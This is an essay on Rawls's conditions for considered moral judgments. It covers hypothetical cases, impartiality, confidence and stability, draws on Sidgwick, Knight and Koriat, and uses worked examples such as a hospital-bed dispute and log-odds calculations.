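Rawls's 1951 ban on hypothetical cases would exclude much of the evidence that moral philosophers now use. It would rule out verdicts on the sheriff and the mob and on Ross's promise worth 1,000 units of good, since both cases are invented. It would also rule out verdicts on trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway tram by letting it kill one, and on experience machines, which would give their users a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both, along with sheriff cases, among the many thought experiments that bear on utilitarianism. Rawls followed the rule himself. He considered illustrating his principles with an imaginary example but used the history of religious persecution instead.

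The ban has some merit. If a reader doubts that the riot would kill hundreds of people, whoever invented the example can only insist that it would, because the sheriff's town is fictional and there are no facts to check. Readers who still doubt it will be judging a different case from the one described. People also have more experience with the kinds of cases that arise in real disputes. Most adults have dealt with broken promises many times and have found out when they judged them too harshly, but hardly anyone has had to decide whom a tram should kill.

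But a theorist who gives up imaginary cases can no longer control the details. A young patient is usually healthier than an old one and more likely to have small children, so a verdict in favour of the younger patient in a real case does not show whether age, health or children mattered. In an invented case, the theorist can change the patient's age and leave everything else the same. Theorists also need imaginary cases for new problems, which Rawls wanted his principles to settle. Often the only way to find out what a principle implies about a practice that does not exist yet is to imagine that practice.

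The ban on imaginary cases also makes Rawls's first two conditions harder to meet, because nobody gains money or loses a job by judging such a case. The ordinary conflicts he preferred, over things like wages, rents and taxes, affect so many people that a disinterested judge is hard to find.

By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls was comparing the theorist's task to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Linguists test their rules on made-up sentences, even ones nobody has ever needed to say. If a sense of justice is a similar ability, theorists should be able to test principles on invented disputes too. The book's central device is also imaginary, an "original position" in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls cautioned that a single counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which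 is presumably true of every theory. He thought it more important to find out how often and how far a theory is wrong.

This advice seems better than the ban. Invented cases help show which features of a situation people respond to, but a theorist should hesitate to reject a whole theory because of one verdict on a very strange case. Sometimes a real case can replace the invented one. For example, officials have punished innocent people to calm a crowd, and readers can study what happened afterwards.

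### Verdicts that come from principles

To enforce the seventh condition, we have to find out how a judge reached her verdict. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls counts a verdict as failing only if the judge can tell by introspection that a principle determined it. Baderin's worry about philosophers applies here, since a judge may have used a principle for so long that she no longer notices it. We cannot detect the principle's influence from the verdict either, because judges in the 1951 paper give their verdicts without stating reasons.

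A researcher can check indirectly whether a verdict depends on a theory, either by asking for the verdict before mentioning any theory or by questioning people who have since given up the theory. Suppose that a former utilitarian still thinks a hospital should always treat the patient who would benefit most. She kept this verdict after giving up utilitarianism, which is some evidence that it did not depend on the theory. The evidence is weak, because habits of thought can outlast the beliefs that produced them.

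The condition excludes the verdicts that philosophers work out from a theory, but not all their verdicts. A utilitarian who sees at once that a friend has betrayed him can count as a judge of that betrayal. The condition also excludes many verdicts by people who are not philosophers, such as those of a hospital committee that applies a written principle for choosing between patients.

Judges meet most of the other conditions unusually well, since in many countries they have secure posts, withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and hear both sides of a real dispute. But they also apply principles as part of their job, so a strict reading of Rawls's seventh condition would exclude many of the settled opinions of jurists that he wanted to draw on, unless legal principles do not count as ethical ones. By 2001, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote him, he was giving judges, umpires and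 referees as examples of people whose verdicts approximate considered judgments, which he could hardly have done if he still held the seventh condition.

A narrower rule would prevent the circularity while excluding fewer judgments. A verdict that someone derived from utilitarianism cannot support utilitarianism, but a theorist can discount it for that purpose only and still ask what supports the principle behind it.

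Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide reflective equilibrium, guarded against circularity at a later stage. His rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint, is that the judgments supporting a principle must not be the same ones that support the background theories meant to confirm it. Suppose a woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle to that effect. She then defends the principle with two theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she accepts the second theory only because of her original conviction, the theories add no support for the principle.

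### A victim's judgment of her own mistreatment

In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected to Rawls's rule about personal stakes. They considered the proposition that nobody should count for less because they are a person of color. A person of color has a strong interest in this being true, so by Rawls's 1971 list she should apparently leave it out when she works out her theory of justice. Kelly and McGrath concluded that leaving it out would be a mistake. Their reason, quoted in Edward's *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests* (2022), is that she will typically be highly justified in believing the proposition whatever she stands to gain from it.

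Where employers discriminate against people of color, white applicants get some jobs they would otherwise have lost, so they too stand to gain or lose by the answer. If a stake on either side disqualifies a judgment, the rule also has the odd consequence that hardly anyone in such a society could use their judgment about this discrimination.

Rawls's 1951 conditions are less open to the objection because they separate the judge from the parties. He pictured people bringing their claims to a kind of ethical court. A woman whose employer dismissed her because of her color could not judge her own case, but the judges would have to hear her before deciding, and they could find in her favor. In 1971 Rawls kept the rule against personal gain, dropped the requirement of a hearing, and counted only the reader's views and his own. If that reader has to set aside her judgment of how others have treated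 her, no separate judge can consider it.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that Kelly and McGrath's example rests on an uncharitable interpretation of Rawls. On their weaker reading of impartiality, the woman should look at the matter as neutrally as she can and ask whether she would still agree if it did not affect her. Her judgment is disqualified only if she holds it solely because of her own interests. Rawls's text gives them some support, since his stated worry was that "excessive attention to our own interests" influences such judgments. But the list mentions only that the person stands to gain, not what led her to the judgment.

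The weaker reading handles the discrimination example well. The woman would presumably object just as firmly if employers treated some other group this way, so her judgment passes. The weaker reading is harder to apply to the thought "I am being treated unfairly here". As Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out, nobody can know before an inquiry whether such a thought comes purely from self-interest, and a person who leaves it out may lose relevant information.

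Critics also worry about requiring calmness, because strong feelings can draw attention to an injustice that people overlook when they are composed. A secretary in the 1950s might have been furious at her employer's advances before there was a term for sexual harassment. She was upset and had a personal stake, so Rawls's 1971 list gives two reasons for setting her judgment aside.

Edward defends the rule and proposes a way to follow it. Suppose somebody tests a principle against the judgments that it was wrong for Jack to murder Sally, David and John-Peter, but forgets that he also murdered Annette and Jane. The omission does no harm, because any principle that implies the first three judgments will also imply the other two. Edward thinks a person of color can likewise leave out judgments about discrimination by skin color. She can rely instead on the judgments that it was wrong for a university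 to dismiss one employee for her height, another for his weight and a third for his tattoo, when none of these affected their work. She has less at stake in these cases, and the principles she finds that imply these judgments will also forbid discrimination by skin color.

This only works if the substitute cases share whatever makes the original one wrong. A principle against dismissing people for traits irrelevant to their work covers both tattoos and skin color. But many people think racial discrimination is worse than discrimination against tattoos, because it has a long history and its victims face it again in their next job and when they look for housing. Someone who considered only heights and tattoos would have no evidence about that difference. Edward allows in a note that, because of past prejudice, some groups may need explicit rules protecting them from discrimination, and he thinks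 Rawls's philosophy is poorly suited to taking such history into account.

The weaker reading is the better reply, because it lets the woman use a belief she has excellent reason to hold. But it makes the rule depend on self-examination. Other people can usually find out whether someone stands to gain from a verdict. They will find it much harder to tell whether she would have reached it with nothing at stake, and she may be wrong about that herself.

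### Five judgments about one hospital bed

Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care and two patients who need it. Anna, who is 71, arrived an hour before Ben, who is 34. Each will probably die without the bed, and they have about the same chance of surviving with it. (The third condition excludes verdicts on invented cases, so imagine that the dispute really took place.) Competent judges elsewhere have dealt with such cases, and nearly all decided that the hospital should draw lots.

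Five people give a verdict. All have the traits of a competent judge, all feel sure, and none will suffer for what they say.

- Anna's daughter is in tears, and says that the bed belongs to her mother because she came first.
- Carla sits on the hospital's ethics committee. She hears both families and then applies the principle that hospitals should save as many years of life as possible, which favours Ben.
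- Dev lives in another city. He has read an interview with Ben's wife and nothing else, and thinks Ben should have the bed.
- Ellen, a nurse, has studied the facts and listened to everyone. She has been looking after both patients and is very upset, but she is certain that the hospital should draw lots.
- Farid is a doctor whom the staff have called in from another hospital. He has heard the same people as Ellen, is calm, and agrees with her.

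| Judge | Verdict | 1951 conditions | 1971 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's daughter | Anna | Fails: she has a personal stake, and other judges disagree | Fails: she has a personal stake and is upset |
| Carla | Ben | Fails: she applied a principle, and other judges disagree | Passes |
| Dev | Ben | Fails: he heard only one side, and other judges disagree | Doubtful: one interview may not be enough to judge well |
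| Ellen | Draw lots | Passes | Fails: she is upset |
| Farid | Draw lots | Passes | Passes |

Ellen's result is perhaps surprising, since the 1951 list is stricter. None of its seven conditions mentions distress as such, though Rawls did distrust the judgments of people under emotional duress, so he might have excluded her. The 1971 list mentions being upset, but it only permits the theorist to set her verdict aside, so a theorist who thinks her distress did not affect it could keep it.

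The verdicts that meet the 1951 conditions are unanimous, and they fit the principles that Rawls proposed in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He ranked claims to a good by need and proposed settling equal claims to an indivisible good by an impartial procedure, such as drawing the highest card. But the stability condition produced some of this unanimity by excluding everyone who disagreed with the earlier judges. If those judges had been evenly divided between drawing lots and choosing the younger patient, Ellen's and Farid's verdicts would also have failed the condition, and the dispute would have yielded no evidence.

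Carla's and Farid's judgments both count under the 1971 conditions, and they disagree. The theorist has to look for a principle that settles the matter, and must consider Carla's reasons as well as her verdict. If the theorist wants to support the principle Carla applied, her verdict adds no support, but the shorter list has no condition that covers this case.

On the weaker reading of impartiality, Anna's daughter should ask herself whether she would still favour the first patient to arrive if Ben had arrived first. She may well have to admit that she would not. But suppose she also complains that a doctor said her mother had already had her life. If she would object just as strongly to someone saying this about a stranger, her complaint counts as evidence under the 1971 conditions too. Under the 1951 conditions, Ellen and Farid would already have heard the complaint when the daughter stated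 her side, and would have had to decide whether it was justified.

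## Confidence as a test of a judgment

All five people who judged the hospital case felt certain, so requiring certainty excluded none of them. Yet they gave three incompatible answers about one bed. If the case has a single right answer, at least three of the five felt certain about a wrong answer.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls required only that a person feel sure of a judgment, and he did not claim that this feeling guarantees anything. He called it "certitude" and distinguished it from certainty, which he defined as a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence. A person can have either without the other. For example, a gambler may feel sure that red will come up next without having any evidence for it. A student who has worked through a valid proof has excellent evidence for its conclusion but may still feel unsure because she keeps suspecting a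 slip.

His reason was only that judgments that seem right to the judge are more useful to study. That is a reason to start with confident judgments, but it does not imply that confident judges are right more often. But he also wrote that his conditions, apart from those that prevent circularity, select the judgments most likely to come from the habits of thought that make a judge competent. Certitude fits that description badly, because one of those habits is keeping an open mind, and an open-minded person who has listened to both families may well end up less sure than Dev, who has read one interview.

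A better defence of the requirement is that Rawls wanted principles to settle questions people find puzzling, and a principle cannot do that if it also has to match their guesses about those questions. Suppose a doctor is sure that she must not lie about a fatal diagnosis and that she need not recite every statistic, but has only a faint hunch about prescribing a placebo. She can use a principle that explains the two clear cases to decide the third, and she loses little by ignoring the hunch. The defence is weaker when a person has many faint hunches that all support the same conclusion.

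The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's 1971 rule against hesitant judgments the confidence constraint. It adds that Rawls later extended the constraint to changes of mind, so that people who revise a judgment to fit a principle must do so "with conviction and confidence".

### The objections

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that excluding unsure judgments defeats Rawls's own purpose. A theorist who is trying to describe a person's moral capacity needs to consider her unsure judgments, because they express that capacity too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection, but it is no reason to dismiss the judgment beforehand. Linguists would make a similar mistake if they recorded only the sentences a speaker was sure about, because they would miss that she finds some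 sentences borderline, which is part of what they want to describe.

This objection is convincing against a theorist who wants to describe how people judge, but less so against one who wants to know what is right. The second theorist can agree that faint judgments express a moral capacity and still leave them out, as an astronomer leaves out observations made through cloud. To answer her, a critic has to show that faint judgments have some value as evidence.

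The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who still sees some appeal in equality and liberty. He has little confidence in these values and no clear idea of what they involve. The constraint removes the few judgments that might have moderated his outlook, although he might have found a principle that supported them. He then has fewer judgments that conflict with his confident ones than he did before he began to reflect.

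The political philosopher Carl Knight argues against the constraint at greater length in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006). He imagines two principles that each give a verdict on the same ten cases. He weakly accepts all ten verdicts of the first principle. He accepts one verdict of the second with complete confidence and has no confidence in its other nine. A theorist who applies the constraint would count only the one firm judgment, which favours the second principle. Yet the first principle fits Knight's outlook better in nine cases out of ten. He allows that the firm judgment might outweigh the rest, but he thinks it bizarre not to count the rest at all.

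Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a citizen who firmly believes that the state should protect people from terrorism. She believes less firmly in a right to privacy, a limit on detention before trial and a right to a public trial. If she sets aside the less firm beliefs, her principles will allow almost any breach of civil rights in the name of public safety, although this conflicts with most of her judgments. Knight calls the requirement to set them aside "quite gratuitous". Firm judgments already have an advantage, because people tend to give up their faint ones first when the two conflict. If someone keeps a faint judgment despite such conflicts, Knight thinks it probably had some merit.

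The example makes the constraint look slightly worse than it is. Someone can be sure that the state should protect its citizens without being sure that it may use any means to do so, and the first belief alone does not justify secret trials. But Knight's complaint still stands, because a theorist who has discarded the judgments about rights has no basis left for limiting those means.

T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher sympathetic to Rawls, defended a milder version. He accepted that a theory should ideally account for all of a person's judgments, including those she holds with little confidence. But since nobody has time to consider them all, he thought a theorist may reasonably begin with the ones she is sure of. Knight doubts that even this starting point is sensible.

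Whether confidence is a good test of a judgment depends on what happens afterwards to the judgments that fail it. Andreazza (2015), in *Equilíbrio Reflexivo Amplo e a Revisibilidade das Crenças Morais*, describes a procedure in which the theorist first removes judgments formed in bad circumstances. From the rest, she picks out the ones she feels sure of, for example that slavery is unjust or that it would be wrong to set fire to a cat for fun. She temporarily sets aside her less firm judgments, such as those on abortion after the third month. She then looks for general ideas that explain the firm judgments and uses those ideas to revise the less firm ones.

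This procedure does not discard judgments merely because they are held with little confidence, but it makes the firm judgments the standard for the rest. In Knight's example, a theorist would bring back the judgments about privacy and trials only to correct them against the conviction about terrorism. Andreazza does allow new experiences and other people's disagreement to reopen the matter. Still, a theorist who starts with the firm judgments to save time would do better to bring back the less confident ones before settling on any general ideas.

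### Deleting or weighing

The constraint excludes every judgment held with less than a certain level of confidence. Knight wants to weight judgments by confidence instead, so that a judgment counts for more the surer the person is of it. A small calculation shows how much the results can differ.

Suppose the citizen is choosing between two principles about detaining terrorist suspects. One allows whatever security requires, and the other sets limits based on individual rights. Exactly one principle is right, and she starts with no preference. One of her judgments, held with confidence 0.9, favours the security principle. Six others, each held with confidence 0.6, favour the rights principle. We can treat each judgment as having a probability of favouring the right principle equal to her confidence in it.

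A judgment held with a confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, or equivalently by adding the natural logarithms of the odds, called log-odds. The one judgment at 0.9, which supports the security principle, has log-odds of 2.20. Each judgment at 0.6 has odds of only 1.5 to 1 and log-odds of 0.405, so the six that support the rights principle add up to 2.43. Discarding judgments below 0.8 confidence removes all six and leaves the security principle with a probability of 0.9. Weighing all seven judgments narrowly favors the rights principle, with a probability of about 0.56.

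The sum is valid only if the judgments are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If the citizen took all six from the same newspaper column, they amount to one judgment with log-odds of 0.41, and the firm judgment easily outweighs it. Even five independent sources would give a total of only 2.03, still too little to outweigh the firm judgment. Full independence is unlikely, because people's views on privacy, detention and public trials usually come at least partly from the same upbringing and politics. Under weighing, whether the faint judgments prevail therefore depends on how many separate grounds she has for them, whereas under the gate that number makes no difference.

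The calculation also assumes that her confidence matches her accuracy, so that the judgments she holds at 0.6 are right six times out of ten. If they are right only half the time, their log-odds are zero, so even a hundred of them would add nothing. If the judgments she holds at 0.9 are right eight times out of ten, the firm one has log-odds of only 1.39, and four faint ones outweigh it. If complete confidence means a probability of 1, its log-odds are infinite and no number of faint judgments can outweigh it. Knight thinks the other judgments in his ten cases might defeat the firm one, so the firm one must have a probability a little below 1.

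A weather forecaster can check her confidence by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 60 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can do this for moral judgments, because there is no independent record of which ones are correct. Excluding judgments below a confidence threshold does not avoid the problem, because a theorist who discards every judgment held with 60 per cent confidence is treating those judgments as worthless as evidence, which is also a rather strong claim about their accuracy.

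### What confidence goes with

Psychologists can compare confidence with accuracy in fields where the answers are known. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat gave 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. After each choice, the students stated how likely they were to be right, from 50 to 100 per cent. Koriat deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. (Whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia would be such a question.) He then sorted the questions by whether a clear majority, at least 28 of the 41 students, chose the same answer, and measured how closely each student's confidence correlated with accuracy.

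| Type of question | Number of questions | Average correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| A clear majority chose the right answer | 35 | 0.47 |
| A clear majority chose the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a student was always surer of right answers than of wrong ones, and −1 would mean the reverse. On the questions that misled most people, students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Their average confidence was 69 per cent, but they got only 23 per cent of these questions right. A rule that weighted their answers by confidence would have counted each answer as evidence for the option chosen, when it was evidence against it.

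Koriat concluded that confidence correlates with how many people share an answer rather than with whether it is correct. He found the same pattern in the better-informed half of the students as in the other half. The two halves did not differ much, with 63 and 53 per cent of answers correct, but the result suggests that choosing knowledgeable judges, as Rawls did, would not by itself make their confidence a good guide to whether they are right.

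Over all 105 questions the correlation was still positive, at 0.24. The majority is right on most ordinary questions, so confidence that goes with the majority answer usually goes with the right one too. How much confidence is worth as evidence in ethics therefore depends on whether moral questions are like ordinary general knowledge questions or like the misleading ones, and nobody can tell which kind a moral question is without already knowing the answer. It may also depend on who picks the cases. Philosophers often choose a case because it poses a problem for some theory, and a collection of such cases is unlikely to be typical of the moral questions people face.

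Koriat (2011) found the same pattern outside general knowledge, when people compared things by eye and researchers could measure the right answer. Koriat and Adiv (2015) reviewed similar evidence from several fields. They explain the pattern by proposing that people who have no ready answer think of a few considerations and choose the answer that most of these considerations favour. The more the considerations agree, the more confident people feel.

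People who share a culture draw on mostly the same considerations, which would explain why those who hold the majority view tend to be more confident, even when nobody knows what the majority thinks. Suppose that 70 per cent of these shared considerations favour one side, and that someone recalls seven at random. The chance that at least six of the seven favour the majority side is about 0.33, while the chance that at least six favour the other side is only 0.004. A person who ends up with the minority view will therefore usually have recalled only slightly more considerations for it than against it, and will feel less sure.

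In *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, Koriat and Adiv (2012) tested this explanation on opinions that cannot be marked right or wrong. They asked 41 students to mark 60 statements true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and repeated the task six times over two days. One statement was that old people are a heavy burden on society, and another was that a supreme being controls the universe. In the first round, confidence averaged 78.9 when students gave the majority answer and 68.7 when they gave the minority one. Students also gave the same answer again 97 per cent of the time when their confidence had been above their own median, and 86 per cent when it had been below. Some of them may have remembered their earlier answers, though that would not explain the gap in confidence between majority and minority answers.

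These statements are social beliefs, not moral judgments, but if moral judgments behave the same way, a confidence gate will tend to remove dissent. Where most people share a prejudice, those who doubt it will on average be less confident than those who share it, so the gate will remove a larger share of the doubts. The man with far-right commitments may be in the majority's position if everyone around him shares them. Weighing judgments by confidence has the same bias, since it gives the doubts less weight, but it keeps them available, and they can gain support from a principle or from one another.

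The findings also bear on Rawls's 1951 list, which required that the judge feel certain and that other competent judges agree. If people feel surer of views that others share, the two conditions partly measure the same thing. A theorist should then not count confidence in a judgment and wide agreement with it as two separate reasons to trust it.

### Confidence and moral cases

The best empirical argument for using confidence comes from research on people's verdicts about philosophical cases. Sceptics had argued that these verdicts change with the order in which people read the cases, and that nobody can tell beforehand which will change. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, reported two studies in which people's verdicts were often stable and participants had some awareness of which ones were. Order did affect verdicts about one well-known case, in which a man's beliefs about the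 temperature are always accurate because of a device in his head that he knows nothing about. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) disputes whether order effects show that people's verdicts are unreliable.

If the order of the questions can change an unsure verdict, a theorist has a reason to distrust it that Rawls did not give. She need not discard it, though, because she can put the cases to people in several orders and see which verdict they tend to give overall. The case of the man with the device is also about knowledge, not morality. Wright's result fits Koriat's, since both found that people are surer of the answers they would give again. But someone who would give the same prejudiced answer on any day, whatever the order of the questions, would pass this test.

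*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment using 135 everyday dilemmas. Participants gave a verdict on a dilemma and said how confident they were. They then saw randomly varied information about how a group had judged it, and answered both questions again. The researchers counted a judgment as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident, and as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or lost confidence. They concluded that people's judgments respond both to how divided the group is and to how certain it is.

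A judgment strengthened in this sense is no more likely to be correct, unless the group was reliable. The experiment also suggests that judges who have learned what others think may partly be reporting the others' confidence as their own, in which case adding up their log-odds would count the same opinion several times. A theorist who wants to weigh judgments by confidence should therefore collect verdicts and confidence ratings before the judges learn what the others think.

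This research doesn't settle how much to trust the firmest moral convictions. Koriat and Adiv chose to study social beliefs because people usually have no fixed answers to questions about them, and they warn that their model might not apply to every type of belief. Someone asked whether slavery is unjust normally has an answer already, and doesn't run through a handful of considerations and choose the side that more of them support. Her confidence may come from having heard the arguments for slavery and found them worthless, or from never having met anyone who disagreed with her. She could give the same confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 100 in both cases, so a theorist who wants to give her conviction extra weight has to ask which objections she has considered and how she answered them.

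## Stability over time and between people

In 1951 Rawls required moral judgments used as evidence to be stable, both over time and between people. If a woman condemns slavery because she has heard the arguments for it and found them worthless, she should give the same verdict next month, and other people who examine those arguments should tend to agree with her.

### Two requirements in one condition

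In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls gave two examples of judgments that fail his stability condition. In one, competent judges decide a type of case one way one day and another way the next. In the other, a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and the rest say they do not know. Rawls excluded all the judgments in both examples, including any that happened to be correct.

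Rawls required both constancy over time and agreement between people, because a judgment can have either without the other. Suppose that on Monday every judge favours drawing lots for a hospital bed, and on Tuesday every judge favours giving it to the younger patient. The judges agree on each day, but none of them is constant. If they instead split evenly among three answers, each may still have given the same answer for forty years.

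Rawls's only stated reason for the condition is that he distrusts verdicts on which competent people disagree. This explains why he wanted agreement between judges. It also explains why he wanted constancy over time, if we think of a judge who changes her mind as disagreeing with her earlier self, who was just as competent. But sometimes the later self knows more. Rawls did not say why the judges in his first example changed their verdict, and it matters a great deal whether they had learned something overnight.

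To apply the condition, a theorist also has to decide which cases are similar. Rawls meant cases with similar relevant facts and similar competing interests. If a committee gives a bed to the older patient in March and to the younger one in April, its judgment was unstable only if the two cases did not differ in any relevant way, and whether age is relevant may itself be in dispute.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

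The nineteenth-century British philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already described both kinds of instability in *The Methods of Ethics*. People often find that they judge the same conduct differently at different times, although they have learned nothing important about it since. And people who seem equally competent to judge often condemn what others approve. Sidgwick thought these experiences make people doubt their particular verdicts and turn to general rules that most people accept.

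He did not think that general rules were safe just because people accept them. Sidgwick set four conditions that a seemingly self-evident proposition must meet to have the highest certainty we can attain:

- Its terms are clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with the other propositions that we accept as self-evident.
- Other people whom we have no more reason to suspect of error than ourselves do not deny it.

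The second condition guards against judgments that come from habit. Sidgwick observed that people know their own society's rules of honour and etiquette at a glance, and often see what is polite as clearly as what is right. They realise only on reflection that the rules of politeness have no authority except custom. He could usually find a conventional element of this kind in other people's moral codes, so he suspected that his own contained one too.

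Sidgwick's reason for the fourth condition was that truth is the same for all minds. If someone else denies what I affirm, one of us is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, comparing the two judgments "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". He meant that I alternate between affirming the proposition when I think about it and being neutral when I think about the person who denies it, not that I stop believing it. He considered this alternation very different from scientific certainty.

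Sidgwick counted disagreement against a proposition, but he did not think agreement was enough to establish it, since someone who accepts a proposition merely because everybody else does has not seen for himself that it is true. *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* describes his fourth condition as requiring that disagreement be absent or explained away, which would let a person keep a disputed belief if she can show what misled her opponents.

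Sidgwick concluded that the rules of common-sense morality generally fail his test. Almost everyone accepts them while they are vague, but people stop agreeing once someone makes them precise. For example, nearly everyone thinks people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds when keeping it requires a far greater sacrifice than anyone expected. A theorist defending a precise principle about promises therefore cannot count everyone who accepts the vague rule as agreeing with it.

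Failing Sidgwick's conditions has milder consequences than failing Rawls's. For Sidgwick, a disputed proposition is not certain but may still be probable, whereas Rawls wouldn't use a disputed judgment at all.

### Which errors each kind of stability removes

Stability over time gives some protection against temporary causes of error. A person who is tired or in a bad mood may make a judgment that she would not make the next day, but a passing cause is unlikely to explain a judgment she makes on many different days. Agreement between people gives some protection against personal causes of error. A private grudge may explain one person's judgment, but it will not explain why strangers with very different lives reach the same one.

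Neither stability over time nor agreement between people protects against a cause of error that is both lasting and widely shared. If a society teaches its children early that some group of people is inferior, most of them may share that view for life. Their judgments about that group will be among the most stable they have.

People may also stick to a judgment out of habit, or because they remember their earlier answer and want to seem consistent. Someone who has never changed her mind about anything may not listen to others, and so may lack the open mind that Rawls required of a judge.

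The value of agreement as evidence depends on how people reached their judgments. Suppose five people independently answer a yes/no question, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If all five agree, they have about a 99 per cent chance of being right. But if something misleads most people about this kind of question, so that each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a unanimous answer has about a 12 per cent chance of being right, and the agreement is strong evidence against it. If all five learned their morals from the same teacher, their agreement may be worth little more than one person's opinion.

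### The reformer

A woman living among slave-owners in 1700 might become convinced that slavery is wrong, though almost everyone around her who passes for reasonable accepts it. Rawls required stability only "by and large", so a single dissenter does not make the majority's judgment unstable, and it counts as evidence while hers does not. If she persuades a third of the competent judges, neither side's judgment is stable, and the theorist has no evidence about slavery. Once she has persuaded nearly everyone, her judgment counts. Her reasons may have been the same throughout, and only the number of people who accept them has changed.

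Under Rawls's method, she can still challenge her opponents' competence, or look for a principle that condemns slavery and that her neighbours' other judgments support. But those judgments may not support any such principle, and her own conviction still doesn't count, even though it may be the best evidence anyone has.

Sidgwick's fourth condition is less demanding. It requires her to become neutral only if she has no more reason to suspect her opponents of error than herself, and she can point out that many of them profit from slavery. This is a good reply because it doesn't rely on their disagreement with her. If disagreement alone were reason enough to suspect them, any crank could dismiss the rest of humanity. Sidgwick also thought that a philosopher's job is "to tell men what they ought to think, rather than what they do think", and he allowed philosophers to depart from common sense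 to some extent.

Disagreement among competent people is a reason to look for an explanation, and to be less confident if there isn't one, but it is a poor reason to discard everyone's judgment.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose that someone answers a set of yes/no moral questions twice, a month apart, and that each question has one right answer. She makes errors at a constant rate *e*, and an error on one occasion does not make an error on the other more likely. Her two answers to a question agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², or if both are wrong, which has probability *e*². (Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same answer.) The probability that they agree is therefore

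(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If she agrees with herself 80 per cent of the time, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.2, so *e* is about 0.11 or 0.89. She may be right about nine times in ten or wrong about nine times in ten, and we cannot tell which from her answers alone.

Her errors will not be independent, because a prejudice that misleads her in May will probably still mislead her in June. But part of the result does not require independence. Suppose she answers 100 questions twice and reverses her answer on 20 of them. One answer in each reversed pair must be wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 answers are wrong and her accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent. On the other 80 questions, she may have been right both times or wrong both times, so her accuracy could be as low as 10 per cent. If she had never reversed an answer, her accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so stability alone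 does not guarantee any accuracy.

Discarding her unstable answers may raise or lower her accuracy. Suppose she guesses on 40 of the questions and never changes her answers to the other 60. This would also produce about 20 reversals. If her 60 firm answers are right, she is right about 80 per cent of the time overall, and dropping the guesses raises this to 100 per cent. If the firm answers are wrong, she is right about 20 per cent of the time, and dropping the guesses lowers this to zero.

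The same calculation applies to two people who each answer the questions once. If they give opposite answers to 20 of 100 questions, their average accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent, although one of them might be right every time.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Researchers can measure instability without knowing which moral judgments are correct. They need only a change that should not affect the verdict, such as reversing the order in which people read two cases.

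Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of cases affected the judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one pair of cases, a person either snatches a life preserver from someone who is drowning or fails to offer their own. Participants rated how good or bad each act was. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tabulated the percentage who rated the two acts the same. Among philosophers with doctorates in ethics, it was 38 per cent in one order and 17 per cent in the other. The corresponding figures were 42 and 23 per cent among academics in other fields, and 44 and 33 per cent among people outside universities.

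The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers who first read cases of harm as a side effect endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who first read cases of harm as a means. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because it suggests that people may adjust their principles to fit judgments that depend on the order of the cases.

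In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect (*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone can divert the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone drops a person into its path through a trapdoor.

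Participants then chose between two programmes for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. One would save a fixed number of people for certain, and the other would save either everyone or no one, depending on chance. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", although the outcomes were the same.

| What varied | Response measured | First version | Second version |
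|---|---|---|---|
| Switch came before or after Push (all participants) | Rated the two acts the same | 24% (before) | 45% (after) |
| Switch came before or after Drop (all participants) | Rated the two acts the same | 46% (before) | 70% (after) |
| Wording of the first disaster case (philosophers) | Chose the gamble | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") |
| Wording of the first disaster case (others) | Chose the gamble | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") |

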